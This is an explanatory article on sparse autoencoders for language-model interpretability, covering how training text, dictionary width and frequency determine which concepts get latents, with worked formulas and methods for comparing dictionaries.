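# How training data shapes what sparse autoencoders learn

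## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it is trained on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those activations into parts that a person can interpret. It is also called a dictionary because it learns a long list of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use dictionaries to find out which concepts a model represents, to monitor for particular concepts, and to change the model's output by strengthening or weakening them. A dictionary learns only from the activations it is trained on, which depend on the text researchers chose to run through the model.

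### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in this literature, the vector has 512 entries. Trying to interpret each entry, or neuron, by looking at which text makes it respond mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

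The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore give each of several thousand concepts its own direction, spread over many neurons, with a little interference between them. This works only if few concepts are present at once, which seems true of text. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the intuition that a whole dataset may span many concepts while a single sentence contains very few.

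If the hypothesis is right, the readable units are directions, and an SAE is a way to search for them. Bricken and colleagues trained one on their one-layer model and found a unit for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this unit is active. No neuron corresponds to this unit. When they searched the 20 examples that most activate each neuron, they found Arabic for only one neuron, in a single example. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the unit responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

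### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, an SAE computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a list $f(x)$ of $M$ non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero. $M$ is the dictionary's width and usually far exceeds $n$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Written out, the reconstruction is

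$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. One latent is one value of $i$. Its row of the encoder decides when it is active and how strongly, and its decoder direction $d_i$ is what it adds to the reconstruction. Much of the literature uses "feature" both for these units and for whatever the model itself represents. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, say "latent" for the learned unit to keep the two apart. A concept may well exist in the model without any latent for it in the dictionary.

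In the original design $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1 .$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term sums the latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ controls the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. Training also holds each $d_i$ at length one. Otherwise, the network could lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to match, without making the activations sparser.

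The $L_1$ penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that should be active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) avoids this with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token, zeroes the rest and minimises reconstruction error alone. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ latents per token across a batch, so some tokens get more than others. The Gemma Scope dictionaries use JumpReLU, in which each latent has a learned threshold and the loss directly penalises the number of active latents. All of these variants average their loss over the training tokens, so how often a concept appears in the training text strongly affects what the autoencoder learns.

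### Three numbers that describe a dictionary

L0 is the average number of active latents per token, $\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)\|_0$. If a dictionary with 16,384 latents has 40, 60 and 80 of them active on three tokens, its L0 over those tokens is 60, or about 0.4% of its width.

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

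Suppose the activations lie at an average squared distance of 200 from their mean and the reconstruction has an average squared error of 30. The dictionary then explains 85% of the variance. On a more uniform corpus, where the average squared distance is 100, the same error gives 70%. The score can therefore differ between corpora even when the dictionary reconstructs them equally well in absolute terms. It also depends on which mean is used. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the mean of the training activations, which raises the score on text whose activations lie far from that mean, because the average squared distance is larger.

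Cross-entropy loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions. The cross-entropy loss is the average of the negative log-probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, define the score in a form equivalent to

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}},$$

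where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace it. With $H_{\text{orig}} = 2.0$, $H^* = 2.2$ and $H_0 = 12.0$, the score is $9.8/10 = 98\%$.

That number is misleadingly high because the baseline is a model with some of its activations set to zero, which predicts text very badly. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 that recovers 98.2% of the loss by this formula, but GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. For this reason Lieberum and colleagues prefer the plain increase, $H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$, which can be large. In an early example, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023)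 replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions. The model's perplexity (the exponential of its cross-entropy) rose from 25 to 40, an increase of 0.47 in the loss.

Good scores on all three measures don't show that the latents are meaningful. A dictionary of unlimited width with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by memorising a direction for each. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a good trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as necessary but not sufficient. In their comparison of more than 200 SAEs, the Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, did slightly worse on the standard scores but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents.

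### From text to training batches

The language model's weights stay frozen. As the model processes text, the pipeline copies the activation vector at one chosen place for each token. This place is often the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Bricken and colleagues instead used the output of the neurons in the model's MLP, the feed-forward block inside a layer.

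The vectors then go into a buffer for shuffling, because neighbouring tokens in a document have related activations and a batch full of them would fit the SAE to that document. One set-up in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) has typical proportions. Its buffer holds roughly 500,000 vectors and refills once training has used half of them. Each update draws a batch of 4,096, so one pass over 300 million tokens takes 73,242 updates. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in buckets of about a million vectors and guessed, without checking, that a perfect shuffle would help little.

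Some teams save the activations to disk so that they can train many dictionaries on them. This takes a lot of storage. Eight billion vectors from one location in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes, and the whole Gemma Scope project saved about 20 pebibytes. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) instead generate activations during training, use each selected vector once and discard it.

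The SAE is trained on activations, not text, and its loss does not depend on what the model does with those activations afterwards. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that its latents could in theory reflect structure in the training data and have no bearing on how the network works. As a control, they trained a dictionary on a transformer with randomised weights. Many of its latents fired on only one particular token. Such latents are easy to describe, so the control's latents had a higher median score on automated interpretability tests than the real model's. Removing the Arabic latent's contribution made the trained model worse at predicting Arabic text, which is better evidence that the latent matters to the network. The control still shows that a dictionary can produce tidy, nameable latents largely from the statistics of its corpus.

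### Which model, which text, which positions

The model, the text, and the token positions that the pipeline keeps determine the distribution of activations a dictionary trains on. The choice of model includes the layer and whether to use a base or chat-tuned version. Most pipelines drop some token positions, typically padding and the beginning-of-sequence token. Published set-ups, including the main configuration of *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), differ in all three choices.

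| Work | Model and location | Text | Positions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | one-layer transformer, MLP activations | the Pile | 250 sampled from each context |
| Lieberum and colleagues, main suite | Gemma 2 base models, every layer of the 2B and 9B versions | same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text | all except start, end and padding tokens |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | FineWeb | start token dropped, and vectors over 10 times a reference length |
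| *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | the Pile, cut or padded to 128 tokens | all 128 |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | ten models, middle layer | WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | all except padding |

Two dictionaries can easily differ in both the model and the text they were trained on. Gemma Scope includes a few dictionaries for the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B that differ from its main suite in both ways, so a difference in what they learned could come from the model or the text.

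The training text can visibly affect which latents a dictionary learns. Peng and colleagues show sample latents from several dictionaries side by side. A dictionary trained on news headlines has latents for how-to questions, Hollywood and cats. One trained on speeches in the US Congress has latents for postal reform, the debt ceiling and North Dakota. The examples from a general corpus include the Byzantine Empire and the symptoms of meningitis. These are selected examples, and the general-corpus ones come from a different language model, so they illustrate the effect but do not measure it.

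Four corpora recur in the experiments:

- The Pile is a collection of about 800 gigabytes of web pages, books, academic papers and code that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. It leans heavily towards science: Bricken and colleagues estimated that at least 1 in 10,000 of its tokens is an abbreviation for a PLoS journal in a citation.
- OpenWebText is an open reconstruction of the corpus behind GPT-2, made of web pages that Reddit users had linked to.
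- FineWeb is a filtered and deduplicated selection from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which the company Hugging Face published in 2024.
- LMSYS-Chat-1M contains one million conversations between members of the public and 25 different chatbots.

### How the Pile became the default, and how much text is enough

Both of the 2023 papers that established the method used the Pile. Cunningham and colleagues studied Pythia models, which had been trained on the same corpus. Bricken and colleagues trained their own transformers on it, choosing it over Anthropic's internal dataset for reproducibility. They used a large amount of it because they thought very large datasets were necessary to characterise the features of a model that had itself learned from a large and varied corpus, and they hoped the volume would capture rarer features. This work led to the convention of training a dictionary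 on text like the model's own pretraining text. Gemma Scope follows the convention closely, although its dictionaries are for Gemma 2 models and the text matches Gemma 1's pretraining data.

Training sets for sparse autoencoders grew quickly. Cunningham and colleagues used between 5 and 50 million activation vectors, and Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. The Gemma Scope dictionaries were each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, depending on width, and the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 was trained on 40 billion. Ghosh and colleagues put the usual range at hundreds of millions to billions. Wider dictionaries need more data. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence grows roughly as width to the power 0.65, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents needs about 4.5 times as much data. This leaves less data per latent as width increases, and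 they note that the trend cannot continue indefinitely.

Whether all this text is necessary depends on the purpose. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with ones trained on 500 million. At 5 million, cross-entropy loss recovered was already close to the reference, but the latents were not. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, they counted a latent as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the reference with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Only 2.2% of latents passed at 5 million activations, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. So two dictionaries can have similar cross-entropy loss recovered while containing largely different latents. The amount of data doesn't explain all of the 71% that failed to match at 50 million, because dictionaries trained on identical data from different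 random starting points also disagree with each other.

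## Why rare concepts get no latent

A dedicated latent is more valuable the more often its concept appears, so a dictionary of limited width ends up with latents for common concepts.

### What a latent is worth

Suppose a concept is present on a fraction $p$ of the training tokens. Where it is present, it adds a vector of length $a$ along its own direction $d$, and nothing else in the activation points that way. Take the original loss, with its $L_1$ penalty, and add a latent with decoder direction $d$. If the latent's activation is $f$, the loss along $d$ on one of these tokens is

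$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f .$$

The derivative, $-2(a-f) + \lambda$, is zero at $f = a - \lambda/2$, which is the best activation. It falls short of $a$ by $\lambda/2$ because of the $L_1$ shrinkage described earlier. The loss is then $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. Without the latent, the whole of $a^2$ stays in the error, so each occurrence saves $(a - \lambda/2)^2$. Averaged over all tokens, the latent lowers the loss by

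$$\text{gain} = p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2 .$$

If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best activation is zero and the latent is useless however common the concept is.

With $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 2$, the best activation is 9 and each occurrence reduces the loss by 81. A concept that appears on one token in a thousand has a gain of 0.081, while a concept of the same strength that appears on one token in 100 million has a gain of 0.00000081. To match the common concept's gain, the rare one would need a value of $a - \lambda/2$ about 316 times larger. JumpReLU and TopK have the same problem because the factor $p$ remains in both. With JumpReLU, the gain is $p(a^2 - \lambda)$. With TopK, latents compete for the $k$ places on each token.

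Every concept with $a$ above $\lambda/2$ has a positive gain, so a dictionary of unlimited width could lower its loss by giving each one a latent. With $M$ latents, the lowest loss comes from covering the $M$ concepts with the largest gains. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, frame this as an allocation problem. If $n_i$ latents go to concept $i$, the total loss is $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$, where $L_i$ is the loss on that concept when it is present and the $n_i$ sum to $M$. When all concepts are equally strong and either present or absent, the best allocation is one latent for each of the $M$ most common concepts, so a wider dictionary covers rarer ones. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss falls as $M^{-\alpha}$, which matches the power-law shape that researchers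 observe in real dictionaries.

### How mixing in domain text changes the gain

In the formula, $p$ is the concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text, and researchers choose that text. Refusals of harmful requests, for example, are scarce on the web and common in chat transcripts. If a share $q$ of the training text comes from a domain where the concept is more common, its frequency in the mixture is

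$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1-q)\,p_{\text{web}} + q\,p_{\text{domain}} .$$

If a concept has a frequency of $10^{-8}$ in web text and $10^{-4}$ in domain text, and domain text makes up 1% of the mixture, then its frequency in the mixture is $p_{\text{mix}} = 0.99 \times 10^{-8} + 0.01 \times 10^{-4} \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-6}$. A training run of 400 million tokens would contain about 404 occurrences instead of 4, and the gain would rise by the same factor of 101. With batches of 4,096 tokens, the run has about 98,000 updates, and without the mixing the concept would appear in about four of them.

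Concepts that appear only in web text become 1% rarer, which hardly matters. But the domain text also raises the frequency of every other concept in that domain, and those concepts compete for the same latents. The 404 occurrences may also be less varied than 404 occurrences from separate documents, since a rare term often appears many times in one document.

### What the simple model leaves out

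The formula assumes that concepts have non-overlapping directions. In superposition, directions overlap, so latents for other concepts can already reconstruct part of a rare concept. A latent dedicated to the rare concept then adds less than the formula predicts.

Two concepts can also share a latent because they always appear on the same tokens. If both have length $a$ and their directions are perpendicular, separate latents have a combined activation of about $2a$, while one latent along the sum of the two directions needs only about $1.41a$. The $L_1$ penalty therefore favours merging them. A similar problem arises when one concept appears only alongside a broader one, as "golden retriever" does with "dog". In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) looked for the point where dictionaries switch from recovering such nested concepts to merging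 them. In 200 training runs on synthetic data, covering 10 of the 165 planned settings, no run recovered all the concepts and none merged them. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the true ones, and about ten times too many latents were active. Since the exact objective is known to favour merging in the two-concept case, training can evidently stop far from the best solution. The gain formula describes that best solution, so it can't predict exactly what a trained dictionary will contain.

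Some concepts also need more than one direction. For example, a quantity that varies around a circle occupies two dimensions, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more and narrower latents. If the concept is common, adding a twentieth latent for it may lower the loss more than adding the first latent for a rare concept. In a simulation with one such concept among many ordinary ones, Michaud and colleagues found that a dictionary of 100 million latents could cover only 3 million concepts. When they trained real SAEs on synthetic shapes whose strength also varied, which they consider more realistic, adding latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They leave open whether language-model dictionaries have this problem.

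Rare concepts are also slow to learn. A latent's decoder direction receives a reconstruction gradient only from tokens where the latent is active, so the average gradient shrinks as the concept's frequency $p$ falls. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) study an update rule that rescales each step by how much it changes the probabilities the dictionary assigns to the data. They prove that this rule gives rare and common concepts the same local learning rate. On synthetic data, their method detected rare concepts well and needed fewer samples than versions that kept the ordinary gradient. This suggests that some rare concepts get no latent because training is too slow to find them, even when a latent would be worthwhile.

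Many latents in a wide dictionary are dead, meaning they never activate after training. The number of live latents limits how many concepts the dictionary can cover, and it can be far smaller than the dictionary's width.

### Frequency and width in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage depends on frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. They trained three dictionaries on the model's middle layer, using text similar to its pretraining data. They counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The live counts below are calculated from each dictionary's width and its share of dead latents.

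| Width | Dead latents | Live latents, approximately | One divided by live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested whether a dictionary covered a concept by running a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" through the model and taking the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent from the text that activates it, and a human rater judged whether the explanation specifically indicated the concept. An explanation that described mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, would just barely pass, but one that described physicists "such as" Feynman would not.

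Wider dictionaries covered more concepts but still missed some. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

They then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and estimated how often each name appeared in a proxy for the dictionary's training text. Concepts with common names nearly always had a latent, and those with very rare names did not. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, and this threshold was similar in all four categories. The chance of having a latent followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against frequency on a logarithmic axis, and the curves for the three dictionaries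 nearly coincided once frequency was rescaled by the number of live latents.

From this, Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. That is an extrapolation, since their largest dictionary has about 80 times fewer live latents. They tentatively explain this relationship with Zipf's law, under which the $n$-th most common item in a collection has roughly $1/n$ the frequency of the most common. If a dictionary covers concepts in order of frequency, its $n$-th latent covers a concept with a frequency proportional to $1/n$.

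The measurements are rough. A search for a name counts false matches, such as "lead" used as a verb, and misses mentions in other languages, although many of the latents respond to a concept in several languages. The count of live latents may also leave out some that work, because a latent that fires on average once per 12 million tokens would have about a 43% chance of staying silent in a sample of 10 million and being counted as dead.

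The dictionary and the model were trained on very similar text, so a concept that was rare for one was rare for the other. Templeton and colleagues say they can't tell whether coverage depends on a concept's frequency in the model's training data or in the dictionary's. This is the biggest uncertainty in choosing training data, because if coverage depends on the model's data, adding domain text to the dictionary's data would help much less than the mixing arithmetic suggests.

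In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) took a 16,384-latent dictionary for Google's Gemma 2B and continued training one copy on general web text and another on physics-related text retrieved from the same corpus. They then sorted the tokens in a set of physics papers by frequency. For each frequency band, they counted the tokens that were among the ten most strongly promoted by at least one latent. The copy trained on physics-related text covered significantly more of the rare tokens. Both copies used the same frozen model, so the difference must come from the dictionary's training data. The token count is a loose measure of concept coverage, since a latent can promote a token without representing the concept it names.

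A LessWrong commenter, responding to the billion-latent estimate under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, also reported informally that an SAE trained only on chess data had only chess latents. However, the underlying model had been fine-tuned on chess too, so this does not separate the two explanations.

### Tests where the true concepts are known

No one has a complete list of a language model's concepts, so later studies of coverage often build synthetic activations by adding together known directions, then check which directions a dictionary recovers.

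Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, represented 3,200 concepts as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at once. Their dictionaries had exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. When all concepts were equally common, the TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them. When frequencies ranged from about 6 in 100 down to about 3 in a million, it recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most common. There were enough latents for every concept in both cases, so the uneven frequencies must have caused the drop.

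Three other designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered only 7% to 9% of concepts when frequencies were uneven. They also recovered almost none when frequencies were equal, so rarity was not the only cause of their failure. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the uneven case. Missing rare concepts barely lowers this score, because the rarest 57% of concepts account for only about 1.4% of all activations in that case.

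In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger benchmark of 16,384 concepts with uneven frequencies, correlations and nesting. They recommend testing dictionaries with only 4,096 latents, because language-model dictionaries always have fewer latents than the model has concepts. None of the designs they tested recovered the concepts perfectly. Every concept in the benchmark has a base frequency of at least 1 in 2,000, so it shows what happens when a dictionary has too few latents but provides little evidence about concepts that appear once in many millions of tokens.

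Rarity causes the same gap in image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, a 2026 study of dictionaries trained on bird photographs, found no dedicated latent for purple underparts, which appear in very few of the photographs. It also found that scores for matching latents to labelled concepts rose with width even when the dictionary was untrained, because a larger pool of latents contains more chance matches. This makes it harder to compare coverage across widths. The human check in the Claude experiment partly guards against chance matches, because their explanations are unlikely to name the concept.

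### What happens to a concept without a latent

A concept without its own latent can stay in the reconstruction error, be absorbed into a broader latent, or be spread over several. In the example with $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 2$, a broader latent whose decoder direction has cosine similarity 0.8 to the concept's direction has a best activation of $0.8 \times 10 - 1 = 7$, which leaves a loss of 51. If the concept's direction is instead an equal mix of four perpendicular decoder directions, each of the four latents has a best activation of 4, and the total loss is 36.

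| What the dictionary does with the concept | Loss per occurrence | Further saving from a dedicated latent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it in the error | 100 | 81 |
| Uses one broader latent | 51 | 32 |
| Uses four perpendicular latents | 36 | 17 |
| Uses a dedicated latent | 19 | 0 |

The better the existing latents reconstruct a concept, the less reason there is for training to add a dedicated one. A concept can therefore be reconstructed well and still have no latent that a person could identify.

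Leaving a rare concept in the error barely affects the usual scores. At one occurrence per 100 million tokens, the concept in the example adds 0.000001 to the average squared error, which is too small to notice in a total error of 30, as in the earlier worked example of explained variance. Its effect on cross-entropy loss recovered is also small because it is averaged over all tokens, including those where the concept is absent.

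Comparing dictionaries of different widths is the easiest way to see broader latents. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The smallest dictionary still reconstructs something about the city's neighbourhoods, but its latent doesn't distinguish them. By contrast, the two larger dictionaries contain a group of latents about earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the nearby part of the smallest. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tested this distinction by moving latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measuring the effect on reconstruction. Some of these latents were finer versions of ones the smaller dictionary already had, and others added information it lacked.

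Several latents can also identify a concept jointly. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Someone searching the latents for "New York City" would match neither. Those two latents are at least easy to name. In Plascencia's experiment, the learned directions were far from any true concept, and a person would have had little chance of naming them.

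### Missing from the dictionary or from the model

To find out whether the model represents a concept that has no latent, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present. The probe should use the same model layer as the dictionary. It needs labelled examples with and without the concept, some held out for testing. If it works on the held-out examples, the model has information about the concept at that layer.

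Comparing a probe trained on the original activations with one trained on the reconstructions shows how much information about a concept the dictionary keeps. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so the first probe is the baseline. If the first probe detects the concept and the second doesn't, the concept is in the reconstruction error. If both detect it, the researcher can test single latents. A latent that activates on the concept and on many related ones is too broad. If no single latent detects the concept but a combination does, the concept is spread over several latents.

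What a probe shows depends on its negative examples. A probe for Richard Feynman that only has to separate him from random text can succeed by detecting physics. To show that the model represents him specifically, the probe has to separate him from other physicists. Asking the model can't replace this test. Sonnet's list of London boroughs shows that the model can recall their names, but not that its middle layer distinguishes between them on a given token.

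When the first probe fails, the model may lack the concept, or may represent it at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read. The probe may also have had too few training examples, which is a particular problem for rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues built some simple probes from the few examples they had used to find latents, and couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activated them most. Someone testing for a rare concept may have to write the examples themselves.

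If the probe detects the concept in the activations, a different dictionary could in principle represent it. If the concept is absent from the activations, neither a wider dictionary nor different training text will help.

### Width or data

A wider dictionary can learn rare concepts without anyone deciding in advance which ones matter, but the compute required grows fast. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, the data it needs grows in proportion to the number of concepts it learns. Compute scales with width times data, so it would grow with the square of the width. Going from 12 million to a billion live latents would take about 7,000 times as much compute, or more if the share of dead latents kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the data needed as growing with width to the power 0.65, which gives about 1,500 times. Templeton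 and colleagues thought it quite likely that their dictionaries were orders of magnitude short of all the features in Sonnet.

Width alone also helps less than the allocation argument suggests. Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries had a latent for every concept and still missed most of the rare ones. When Karvonen and colleagues widened dictionaries without adding training data, reconstruction improved, but most designs got worse at detecting and separating concepts. They suspect that broad latents had split into narrower ones. Vafaii and colleagues found that standard dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B mostly stopped improving on similar tests between 16,000 and 524,000 latents, while theirs kept improving. At the largest width, their dictionary matched Gemma Scope's on a concept-detection benchmark after about 6 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. This suggests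 better training could replace some of the data, although a general benchmark is weak evidence about concepts as rare as one in 100 million tokens.

When the subject is known, changing the training text greatly reduces the number of latents and the amount of text needed to learn a concept. In the mixing example, including 1% domain text raises a concept's frequency from one in 100 million tokens to about one in a million. By the relation Templeton and colleagues measured, that lowers the number of live latents needed from about 100 million to about one million. It also reduces the text needed for 404 occurrences from about 40 billion tokens to 400 million.

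These savings are probably overestimated. The relation comes from a broad corpus, where a concept's frequency roughly indicates its rank among all concepts. Adding domain text makes thousands of other concepts more frequent too, so the target concept's rank may improve much less than its frequency. If a researcher adds physics text to the training data for a narrow dictionary, the latents may go to the most common physics terms and leave the rare ones uncovered. Retrieving more specific text, or changing the loss to give more weight to poorly reconstructed examples, can help cover rarer concepts. Both methods require the researcher to choose a subject, but not to list its concepts in advance.

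## Measuring how much two dictionaries differ

To test whether changing the training text changes the latents, researchers compare dictionaries trained on each text. The order of the latents is arbitrary because shuffling them doesn't change a dictionary's output, so latent 5 in one dictionary need not correspond to latent 5 in another. A comparison must therefore either match up the latents or use measurements that don't require matching.

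### Pairing latents by direction

The simplest method takes each decoder direction in dictionary A and finds the most similar direction in dictionary B:

$$s_i = \max_j \cos\left(d_i^{A}, d_j^{B}\right).$$

Researchers then average $s_i$ over all latents or report the share above a threshold, often 0.7. That threshold is well above chance, since a random direction in a 768-dimensional space, the size of GPT-2's activations, has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with its best match among 16,384 other random directions. But 0.7 is a loose standard, because a direction that just meets it accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length.

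Several latents in A can have the same nearest neighbour in B. Suppose each dictionary has two latents with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Maximum cosine similarity pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, so it counts two matches to a single latent. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.60 + 0.90 is more than 0.95 + 0.10. Only the second pair passes the threshold. A1 scores low because its nearest neighbour, B1, is paired with A2, so a low score for one latent can result from competition with another.

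With real dictionaries the two methods mostly agree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found an overlap of about 98% between the sets of latents that each method counted as matched.

Comparing only decoder directions ignores the encoder, which determines when a latent fires. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, therefore run the Hungarian algorithm separately on the encoders and the decoders. They count a latent as shared only if both runs match it to the same latent in the other dictionary and the encoder and decoder cosine similarities are both at least 0.7.

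Even this stricter test doesn't examine the tokens on which the latents fire. It also handles splitting badly. If B covers one of A's concepts with three narrower latents, a one-to-one pairing leaves at least two of them without a proper partner, so they look new even though A already covered that concept.

Shared starting weights can also inflate the number of matches. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect this explains some of the agreement that other researchers found between Gemma Scope dictionaries from adjacent layers.

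### Comparing activations on the same text

Another approach is to run both dictionaries over the same text and record each latent's activation frequency, the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Histograms of these frequencies on a logarithmic scale show whether one dictionary has more latents that rarely fire, more dead ones, or more that fire on almost every token. Drori's novelty histograms, described later with domain dictionaries, are a related tool.

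Frequency histograms don't show which concepts the latents represent. Two dictionaries could each have 1,000 latents that fire on one token in a thousand and share none of them. The histograms also depend on the evaluation text. A latent for refusing harmful requests could look dead on Wikipedia but fire often on chat transcripts.

Comparing the tokens on which two latents fire gives more detail. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the F1 score to decide whether a dictionary has recovered a known feature, and the same score works for a pair of latents. If one fires on 100 tokens, the other on 200, and they share 90, the score is $2 \times 90 / (100 + 200) = 0.6$. The second latent fires on most of the first's tokens but also on many others, which could easily go unnoticed if we compared only their directions. Rare latents need a long evaluation text,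 because otherwise the score will be based on only a few tokens.

### Testing for a known concept

To test for a particular concept, researchers can apply the probes from the previous section to single latents. They find the latent that best separates the labelled examples and measure its accuracy on held-out ones. This method, called sparse probing, also works with a small group of latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the best one, two and five latents, along with a probe that uses all the latents, to detect concepts spread over several latents.

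Such a test covers only the concepts that someone thought to label, so it can confirm that chat data produced a refusal latent, but it can't find unexpected differences between the dictionaries.

### Why equal reconstruction does not mean equal latents

Reconstruction scores are the easiest thing to compare, but they are weak evidence that two dictionaries have the same latents. Consider a simplified dictionary that is linear, so its latents can be negative, and that has as many latents as dimensions. Dictionary A uses the four coordinate axes as its decoder directions. Dictionary B uses

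$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

These are also perpendicular and of length one, so B is a rotated version of A. Dictionary A represents the activation $(2,0,0,0)$ with one latent at 2, while dictionary B represents it with all four latents at 1, and B's four contributions add up to exactly $(2,0,0,0)$. The two dictionaries give identical reconstructions for every activation, yet every direction in A has a cosine similarity of either 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in B, so no pair of directions matches at the 0.7 threshold.

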